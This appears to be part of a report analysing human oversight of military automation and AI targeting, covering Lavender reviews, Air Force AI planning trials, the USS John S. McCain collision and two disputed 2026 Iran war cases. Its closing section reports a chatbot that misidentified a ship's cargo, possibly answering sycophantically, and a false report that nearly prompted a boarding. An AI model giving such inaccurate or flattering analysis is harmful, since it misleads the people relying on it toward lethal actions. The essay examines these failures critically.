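A shortage of time does not explain very well why the crew reported the climbing airliner as descending. Comparing two altitude readings might take 15 seconds, and the crew had nearly 15 times that long (*r* was nearly 15). According to Fogarty's investigation, stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role. Crew members who expected an attack seem to have heard and reported one.

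The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat to his ship. Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not flying towards it, so the two captains did not face the same decision. Still, this suggests that a few minutes could be enough time to assess an aircraft for people in a calmer position.

The check was also slower because the display had no climb-or-descent indicator. With an arrow on the screen, a glance would have been enough. A poor display can therefore lower *r* even when the time available stays the same.

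Kahn and colleagues seem to go too far in writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The altitude data were correct, but people still had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. The Vincennes crew seems to have misread the data under stress, partly because of a bad display, and then to have had little time to correct the mistake.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

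The best-known claim about rushed approval concerns Lavender, software that Israel used during the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources said that early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male, even though the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

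The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that the target was lawful.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the account, calling the reporting that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect" in a footnote that cites a Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin from later in 2024. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. A footnote is weak grounds for dismissing six people with direct experience, but anonymous accounts are hard to verify, and the officers may have described practice in only some units.

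The two explanations may be compatible. One of Abraham's sources said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At that rate, 60 targets would take 20 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would allow eight minutes for each. If the officer's account is accurate, lack of time can hardly have been the only reason his reviews were so short, unless he had a great deal of other work. The sources also described pressure from superiors to produce more targets. If commanders accepted a low standard of evidence, reviewers would have had little reason to take longer, and hiring more reviewers would not have changed that.

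### The case for speed

Delay can also lead to deaths, because a mobile missile launcher may fire and leave while an analyst waits for a second photograph. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", as Klare reports. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for urgent policy attention to autonomous targeting, but it also accepts that AI can process information faster than any human team and that there is a serious case for using it.

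The value of a check depends on how quickly the target may disappear. Suppose 2% of a tool's recommendations are wrong, a ten-minute check catches 80% of the errors, and one valid target in ten escapes during the delay. Over 1,000 recommendations, checking prevents 16 wrongful strikes and loses 98 valid targets. The check is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than about six times as bad as a lost target, which it often will be when civilians are at risk. If the targets are factories, checking takes analysts' time but loses almost no targets.

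Missile defenders cannot choose to wait. If a missile is 60 seconds from a base and a full check takes three minutes, the missile will hit before the check is finished. Commanders can set safe routes for friendly aircraft and limits on when the system may fire in advance, but once a missile is on its way they have to rely on the machine or on a very quick human judgement.

Automation can also free time for people to think. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. *r* could rise if commanders kept even a tenth of the other 1,980 to check targets, but it may fall if they strike more targets or reduce staff instead.

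### What the Air Force's experiments measured

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in two-week experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The DASH experiments are among the few in the military to report both speed and quality.

In the second, in the summer of 2025, seven teams built software to choose the best weapon for a given target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, however, Major General Robert Claude said that not all of the software's options were workable. It produced ten in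 about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but it might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

These times cover only producing a plan, which someone still has to check. If checking one option takes five minutes, the whole process takes just over five minutes instead of 16. But if commanders see the eight-second figure and begin to expect a decision every minute, *r* falls to 0.2. Checking all 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take 100 hours, so officers would have to trust the software to rank the good ones highest.

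The third experiment produced stronger results. Participants from the United States, Canada and Britain planned full courses of action, such as a bomber's route with the refuelling and air-defence suppression it would need. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard. An unchecked plan from that tool would therefore have been more likely to meet the standard than a plan made by a person.

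The comparison somewhat favours the software because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force, does not report how many plans the figures cover. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Since the earlier tools had trouble with cloud, the 97% figure might not hold in bad weather.

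The Air Force combined tools from the first three experiments in May 2026. In Henley (2026), *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one officer says his team had needed 50 to 60 minutes for a single task but could complete five or six in that time with the software, or about one every ten minutes. Henley says the quality of the plans improved during the experiment but gives no figures. Elizabeth Frost, who led the research for a later sprint, says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention. This supports the idea that speed leaves more room for judgement, but the share of bad plans that operators rejected at each speed would be stronger evidence.

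### The September 2026 hearing and a proposed rule

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. None of the five represented the Defense Department, so the hearing did not test the criticism against the military's own figures.

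Responding to critics, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ. He and the critics could both be right, because a person can make every decision without having enough time to make each one well.

A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would go further than requiring approval. Commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after the bill became law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt, which makes sense given how little time it allows for checking.

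The effect of requiring verification would depend heavily on what counted as verification. At the Iran campaign's average of 342 targets a day, a 20-minute check of every target would require about five analysts on duty around the clock, and a four-hour check would require 57. A commander could also comply in seconds by looking up the target in an old database, which would not show that a building had since become a school.

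## Brittle handoffs: control and information lost in transfer

People with enough time to decide may still lack the control or information they need because it was lost in a handoff. A handoff is a transfer of control, responsibility or information between a machine and a person, between people, or between systems.

Control passes between machine and person when, for example, an autopilot switches off and the pilots must fly. Responsibility passes between people or units when a new watch takes over a ship's bridge, or when one headquarters assigns another to track an aircraft. Information passes between systems when a radar sends its tracks to another radar, or when software copies intelligence into a list of targets. In a disputed case from the 2026 Iran war, an analyst's note reportedly never reached the target database.

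A handoff is brittle if it works in routine conditions but fails when conditions change. The touch-screen navigation system that the US Navy began fitting to destroyers around 2011 had such a handoff. According to Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the system for the news organisation ProPublica, one component malfunctioned when it had to track more than 150 ships. The Navy told sailors to delete some ships before the total reached that limit. A destroyer in the open ocean would probably never come near the limit, so it mattered only in crowded waters, where the crew most needed to know about every ship.

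A brittle handoff can work for years before it fails, which gives its users good reason to trust it. They would soon notice a handoff that failed one time in ten whatever the conditions, and would take precautions.

### The steps of a control handoff

When a machine returns control to a person, five things have to happen in order:

1. The machine has to raise an alert. It cannot do so if it does not detect the problem. Breaking Defense describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot apparently could not distinguish a white lorry from the bright sky behind it. The car did not brake, and the driver, who habitually took his hands off the wheel, did not brake either.
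2. The person has to notice the alert. Someone who has heard dozens of false alarms may ignore a real one, and someone busy with another task may not hear it at all.
3. The person has to understand what has happened. In 2009 the airspeed indicators on Air France Flight 447 froze and the autopilot disengaged. The fault was minor, but several alarms went off and the surprised pilots could not work out what was wrong.
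4. The person has to decide what to do. Written procedures help only if somebody foresaw the situation, and two people may each expect the other to decide.
5. The person has to act, using controls that may now work differently. One of the Air France pilots kept pulling back on the stick. In the normal flight mode the automation would have overridden him, but in the emergency mode, which the pilots had met only in simulations, it did not. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing 228 people.

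A handoff fails if any of its five steps fails, so small failure rates add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time once the previous one has succeeded, the whole handoff works about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). If unfamiliar conditions reduce each step's success rate to 80%, the handoff works only about 33% of the time.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who take over a task from a machine they have been supervising tend to perform it worse than people who have been doing it all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing mainly on factories and power plants.

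She argued that experienced operators keep in mind predictions and decisions about what the plant will do next, rather than raw readings, and that these take time to build up. Operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly does not have that time. If an operator needs 15 minutes to build this understanding and has one minute, the ratio *r* of available to necessary time is about 0.07.

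Having people watch the machine more closely does little to solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could effectively monitor a display where little happened for no more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. To keep operators attentive, some plants made them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so the operator takes over only after the fault has grown too large to control.

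In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses coded rules to reach decisions, and then made it fail. Participants who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. Awareness suffered less when people had kept more control over the task. The researchers thought it suffered probably because participants had stopped working things out and were only taking in the program's output. Since a laboratory experiment leaves little time for skills to fade, this suggests that even a well-practised operator can be slow to take over.

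### The loss of skill

Skills fade over a longer period. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long time monitoring, a former expert may perform like a novice again. If the process then responds strangely, that operator will find it hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy adjustment. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. This is a problem because people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

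Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time were relying on people who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would never have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

Some evidence suggests that newer AI tools also weaken skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards.

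The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. The doctors may also have looked less carefully because they were used to having help, which is more a change of habit than a loss of skill. The distinction might not matter much to a military unit whose software fails in combat, although habits are probably quicker to restore than skills.

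### USS John S. McCain, 21 August 2017

The destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the busy Singapore Strait before dawn. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48.

The McCain had received its touch-screen navigation system a year earlier. Miller and colleagues report that the system issued 63 alerts that August, most about steering, and that the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had come to distrust it. At 4:36 that morning he ordered the steering into backup manual mode, which he found simpler. Sailors at both consoles had to confirm a transfer of steering in the normal, computer-assisted mode, but in backup mode any station could take control without that confirmation. The design let sailors elsewhere on the ship take over at once if an attack destroyed the bridge.

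At about 5:19 Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage steering and speed together. He ordered the helmsman to keep the steering and a sailor at the next console, called the lee helm, to take over the speed. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) gives the timeline:

- **5:20:39.** The lee helm console takes control of steering, which nobody had ordered. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right against the current, and it now moves to the centre.
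- **About 5:21.** The helmsman reports a loss of steering. The ship is turning slowly left, and the tanker is about 580 yards away.
- **5:22:07.** Sanchez has ordered the ship to slow down, but the lee helm sailor slows only the left propeller. The controls for the two propellers are no longer linked, and the right one keeps driving the ship further left.
- **5:23:01.** Sailors at a backup station in the stern take control of steering.
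- **5:23:16.** The helmsman's console on the bridge takes it back.
- **5:23:27.** The stern station takes control again, in the fifth transfer of steering.
- **5:23:58.** The ships collide.

The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) that the crew could have steered the ship at any time. But for the first two minutes and 22 seconds, the sailor whose console controlled the rudder did not know that it did. The captain had ordered a transfer of responsibility between two people, and the software had carried out a different transfer from the one everyone on the bridge thought had happened.

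Investigators never established exactly how this happened. The NTSB thought someone had probably taken the steering from the lee helm console by mistake, but the three sailors nearby all denied it.

### Design, training and procedure on the McCain

The table separates the causes of the three main errors.

| Error | Design | Training | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering moved to the wrong console and nobody noticed | Backup mode required no confirmation; only a small box of green text named the station in control | The lee helm sailor had come from a cruiser without this system and had inadequate training on it | The bridge's written instructions did not explain how to transfer control |
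| Only one propeller slowed | The two controls could separate during a transfer, and the touch screen gave no physical sign of it | The crew had rarely practised dividing steering and speed | The Navy's manual did not mention the button that links the propellers |
| The bridge took steering back from the stern | A red override button gave control to whichever station pressed it | Many sailors thought the bridge's button sent control to the stern | The bridge's instruction booklet was out of date |

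ProPublica's *How we reconstructed the flawed navigation controls* reports the gap in the manual. The journalists had to interview a former Navy technician and a McCain sailor to find out how the menus worked.

Better training would probably have prevented the collision even with the same console. According to the NTSB findings reproduced by PassageMaker, if the crew had pressed the red button on the bridge as soon as the helmsman reported the problem, they would have regained steering and likely avoided the tanker. But the chief petty officer responsible for training the helm sailors had received at most an hour of instruction. The findings also describe the bridge crew, particularly the lee helm sailor, as acutely fatigued.

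A better console might also have prevented it. Ding's *Machine Failing* reports that the Navy modernised the system without consulting its own experts on how people use machines, and that replacing mechanical throttles with touch screens went against those experts' design principles. Crews regularly disabled the touch screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident.

### Was it a bug, negligence or a brittle handoff?

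A handoff can fail even when the software works as specified and people act reasonably on what they know. Such a failure involves neither a software bug nor negligence. Engineers can in principle find a bug with nobody at the controls, by checking the program's behavior against its specification. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a competent person would have taken with the same training, information and time.

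The McCain's navigation system had bugs. It had crashed when combining radar images with data from the navigation computer, and its false alarms helped persuade Sanchez to use backup mode. But the design allowed the unwanted transfer of steering, and the NTSB found no malfunction in the steering system. Correcting every departure from the specification would have left that hazard in place. Ding objects that investigators who count only such departures as software failures can declare the software flawless and blame the crew.

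The case for negligence is stronger. The US Navy publicly attributed the collision to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". Sanchez had rejected his officers' advice to bring extra specialists to the bridge before entering the strait, because he wanted the crew to get more rest. In its report, the Navy judged that a collision would have been unlikely if he had taken the advice. He and the chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

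Negligence doesn't explain the sailors' confusion very well, though. In the same statement, the Navy admitted that nobody on the bridge had been properly trained to use the console in a steering emergency. A more careful crew with the same training would have had much the same trouble working out who was steering. The Navy also treated the hazard as common to the whole class of ship, warning all its destroyers that the system allowed accidental transfers of control and requiring captains to divide steering and speed between two sailors. Sanchez had divided them too, but he made the mistake of doing it without preparation and among other ships.

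The McCain collision therefore seems to have resulted from a brittle handoff that one officer's poor decisions made more dangerous. Extra people on the bridge might have caught the error in time, but it came from a console that few of its users understood. The NTSB put the main responsibility on the Navy's ineffective oversight of the ship.

### More automation or more operator involvement?

Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews, calls the region between manual control and full, reliable automation the "dangerous middle ground". The machine does enough of the work that its operators lose track of what it is doing, but it is not reliable enough to run unsupervised. Militaries can try to leave this region by returning to manual control or by making the automation full and reliable.

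The argument for more automation is strongest when failures develop quickly. Bainbridge held that if a fault becomes critical within seconds, a plant needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable.

The more reliable an imperfect automated system is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. Accidents may still become rarer overall. A more accurate targeting tool, for example, can be safer even if its operators catch a smaller share of its errors.

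Operators who are more involved stay informed and in practice. Bainbridge suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impractical. Operators may welcome this. At one plant she knew of, they switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. Greater involvement also means more work and more chances for human error. She cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

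*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several ways of dividing a simulated control task between a person and a computer. People benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen action, but only while it worked normally. After a failure, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. The arrangement that works best in normal conditions may therefore be wrong for a unit that expects an enemy to disrupt its systems.

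On the McCain, Sanchez had chosen a less automated mode, which removed the confirmation step that would have stopped an accidental transfer. After the collision, the NTSB recommended that destroyers with the system stay in computer-assisted mode except in emergencies. The Navy also decided to bring back physical throttles, which sailors overwhelmingly preferred in a survey, according to Task & Purpose. More automation and physical throttles are compatible, because the mode affects who has control, while the throttles affect how a sailor feels and sees the propellers' speed.

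Igor Cherepinsky, who led autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense about another approach. The automation would stay on throughout a flight, monitoring the pilot during manual flying and returning tasks only when the pilot was ready. This could have helped the crew of Flight 447, who had no warning before they had to fly the aircraft themselves. It would help an air-defence crew with one minute to decide much less, since waiting for the operator to be ready could take up most of that minute.

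## Two disputed cases from the 2026 Iran war

Twice during the war with Iran, the American military acted on wrong information that somebody could have corrected. On the first day of the war, its missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. US records still listed the school as part of a naval base. That spring, American forces also prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had written with help from an AI chatbot. Most of the details in both cases come from unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not published a full account of either.

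### How the school became a target

Seven links connect the site's history to the strike. "Established" means images, physical evidence or named officials support the link. "Reported" means the evidence is press accounts, mostly from unnamed people, which the Pentagon has not confirmed. "Disputed" means the accounts conflict.

1. **The site changes use (established).** Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force with a naval base there. By 2016 a fence separated the two. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* lists other changes: the watchtowers had gone, there were three public entrances and a painted sports field, and the walls were blue and pink.
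2. **The target record stays the same (reported).** The Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the building as part of the base. Several news outlets described this as the core finding of a preliminary US military inquiry.
3. **An analyst notices the changes (reported).** In 2019 the analyst flagged them in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.
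4. **Officials bypass warnings about old data (reported).** Three unnamed sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify it for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives their account.
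5. **The Maven Smart System recommends the site (disputed).** Bloomberg, citing people involved in the internal review, reported that Maven included the site among those it recommended for the first day, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials had earlier called an AI error unlikely.
6. **The last checks miss the school (reported).** Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts. It is unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target.
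7. **The missiles hit (established).** Video and missile fragments point to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. Central Command's Admiral Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the military has not officially accepted responsibility.

The strike came between 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., when at least 170 pupils were in the school. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. Just Security counted three missiles, while a UN fact-finding mission counted two. It is not known whether anyone reassessed the target between impacts. If the military had programmed all the missiles in advance, the first explosion could not have prompted anyone to reconsider.

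Estimates of the death toll range from 157 to 182. The UN mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people died. Iranian health officials put the toll above 165, according to ProPublica, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. Iranian state media gave the highest figure, 182, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers. The UN mission's figure is probably the best starting point because it comes from an outside investigation.

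### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The preliminary findings reached the press within two weeks of the strike and contradicted President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran.

More than 120 Democratic members of Congress then wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it, Common Dreams reported. Central Command had already declined to discuss AI's role while the investigation was under way.

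Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a publication date by the 26th. Bloomberg reported two days later that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 23 October, and it does not appear to have done so since the elections.

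The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of an ...". Lawyers disagree about how easy this would be to prove. According to Just Security, intent would be hard to establish if nobody in the targeting chain knew that the building was a school. Marta Bo, a researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), argues that the failure to verify was so obvious that it would be difficult to deny that planners at least accepted the risk. CNN's report of bypassed warnings gives Bo's view some support, although a warning that data are old is much weaker than one that a building is a school.

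### People, stale data or AI?

Early accounts of the school strike mostly cleared AI of blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the compound would have been a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance. They said it probably came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers had examined. The military mainly used AI for unknown or moving targets, so it had less need of AI for a fixed site it already knew about.

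Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. A closer look at satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. The Asser Institute likewise thought in March that human error was the key factor and that Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, was unlikely to be the primary cause.

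Bloomberg's later investigation attributed a larger role to Maven. Its sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the software had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Klare also reports that the school was on an AI-generated target list, but describes AI's part in the strike as unclear.

Maven probably played some part. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the software supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. But Maven can handle a target without influencing the decision to strike it.

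Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select targets. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) quotes Cooper as saying that the final decision is "always made by a human". Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, but he cited no findings from the inquiry.

These accounts can largely be reconciled. Albergotti's sources explain how the wrong label got into the records, and Bloomberg's explain why nobody removed the site from the list. The Pentagon's account covers who had the authority to approve a strike, but not how carefully that person examined the target. People may have made the original error, Maven may have repeated it, and staff may then have trusted the result too much. Just Security suggests that AI may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence.

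The remaining disagreement is whether staff would have checked the site more carefully if it had come from an ordinary list. Bloomberg's account deserves somewhat more weight here, because its sources took part in the internal review, whereas Albergotti's spoke less than three weeks after the strike. But all these sources were unnamed, and people close to a disaster may have reasons to blame software or another office. Records of what staff did with Maven's recommendations would be much better evidence.

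### Which failure does each link show?

The table compares each link with the failures described earlier and indicates whether it would have happened without AI. The last column is a matter of judgement, particularly for the last three rows.

| Link | Most likely failure | Would it have happened without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody updated the record after the site changed | Ordinary data error | Yes |
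| The analyst's note never reached the database | Brittle handoff | Yes |
| Officials bypassed warnings about old data | Compressed tempo, or a decision to accept the risk | Possibly, but a smaller target list would have left more time |
| Staff accepted Maven's recommendation | Miscalibrated trust, perhaps automation bias | Not in this form, though staff might have trusted an ordinary list as much |
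| The last checks missed the school | Unclear | Quite possibly |

**The data error** has little to do with AI. The US military's central target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. The US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020, but the automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map.

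**The analyst's note** is a good example of a brittle handoff. The analyst's tool could not update the target database, which did not matter while the site was still a naval base. It mattered only once the site had changed, when commanders most needed the analyst's information. CNN's sources described a surveillance tool that detected the changes but whose findings did not reach the database. This may be the same episode, in which case the two reports support each other.

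Automation bias does not explain the bypassed warnings, because staff who ignore a correct alert are relying on the machine too little. Lack of time is a more natural explanation, since analysts reportedly could not update all the information before the strikes began. But the school had been separate from the base for about ten years, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, so by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

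The warnings may also have been too common to be useful. Suppose 700 of 1,000 targets carried an alert about old data, but only seven of those sites had changed. An analyst who followed up the alerts would find nothing wrong 99 times in 100 and might stop taking them seriously. Even so, checking all 700 for 20 minutes each would take about 233 hours, or one working day for 30 analysts. If the real numbers were similar, it would be hard to justify skipping the checks for lack of time.

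**The reliance on Maven** comes closest to automation bias. Evidence against the recommendation was available in commercial satellite imagery and online, and the stakes justified looking for it. But information is missing about how much time individual staff had and what they did. Bloomberg's sources described excessive confidence, which is an attitude rather than a behavior. To show automation bias, investigators would need to know how often staff opened a recent image before accepting a target, and how many wrong recommendations they rejected.

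Reviewers normally check each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. These last checks are the hardest to judge because nobody has said publicly whether reviewers did them for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip target vetting on the first day of a campaign.

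Old pictures may not fully explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the fence had been up for at least three years. If so, reviewers could have seen a separate site with a sports field, but the record listed it as military. Albergotti reports that without older pictures for comparison, they would have had little reason to doubt this. The wrong label could therefore have misled them even if no AI had recommended the target.

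Nothing published so far suggests that Maven malfunctioned. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that AI-supported systems in the war had largely performed as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. At Minab, Maven seems to have correctly processed an inaccurate record.

### The changes to Maven and to targeting procedure

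Bloomberg reported in September that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the software, had made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) summarises the report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more information from public sources, such as maps and websites, and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

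These changes address a real weakness. A tool that compared the target list with public maps might well have flagged the Minab school, because the school was easy to find. To be an independent check, the tool would have to use evidence other than the Defense Intelligence Agency's old label. If it reread the same record, it would probably reach the same wrong conclusion.

But the changes also shift part of the problem from finding wrong targets to acting on warnings. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and the new check flags nine of them along with 5% of the 990 valid ones. Analysts then have about 59 targets to examine instead of 1,000, and only one wrong target goes unflagged. This would be a great improvement over a hurried review that caught four of the ten, but only if people act on the flags. CNN's sources said that officials had bypassed the earlier warnings. If officials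 did so again, all ten wrong targets could get through.

Unflagged targets present a different risk, because staff may come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a site is military. If they stopped looking for themselves, that would be an omission error. The software will probably miss the difficult sites, such as a small clinic with no sign on its roof and no listing online. An enemy could also exploit the check, for instance by registering a weapons store as a school on public maps. A person would still have to resolve the conflicting information, which would take time.

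Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it detects that a naval facility has become a school, someone still has to change the official record, or another command may later rely on the old one. The analyst's 2019 finding reportedly got lost this way. Because the analyst had already detected the change, connecting the databases and finishing the replacement for MIDB would do more to prevent that failure than improving the software's ability to detect changes.

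Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another deadly error, and there is little evidence yet about the effect of the changes. The record of AI-assisted targeting elsewhere gives some reason for caution. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after its introduction, though other changes in the campaign could account for that.

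### The false report about a Chinese ship

The second case ended without violence. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN story published on 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported that American forces had nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. According to an intelligence report, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

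The most detailed summary of their account is Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot a question based on intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to help write up this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

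Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. Officials then re-examined the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding.

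The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and that Central Command did not immediately respond to one from the news agency AFP. The military has therefore neither confirmed nor denied the story publicly.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot judge how understandable the mistake was. Many nuclear components have civilian uses, and mistaking an industrial pump for one used to enrich uranium would be more understandable than inventing a cargo that no source mentioned. It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used or how they worded the query. A question such as "Could these parts be for nuclear weapons?" might have led to a sycophantic answer.

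It is also not known what caught the error. The closer look may have been a required step before any boarding, or one sceptical officer may have asked to see the sources. A required step would probably catch similar errors in future, but the military cannot count on a sceptical officer being present every time.

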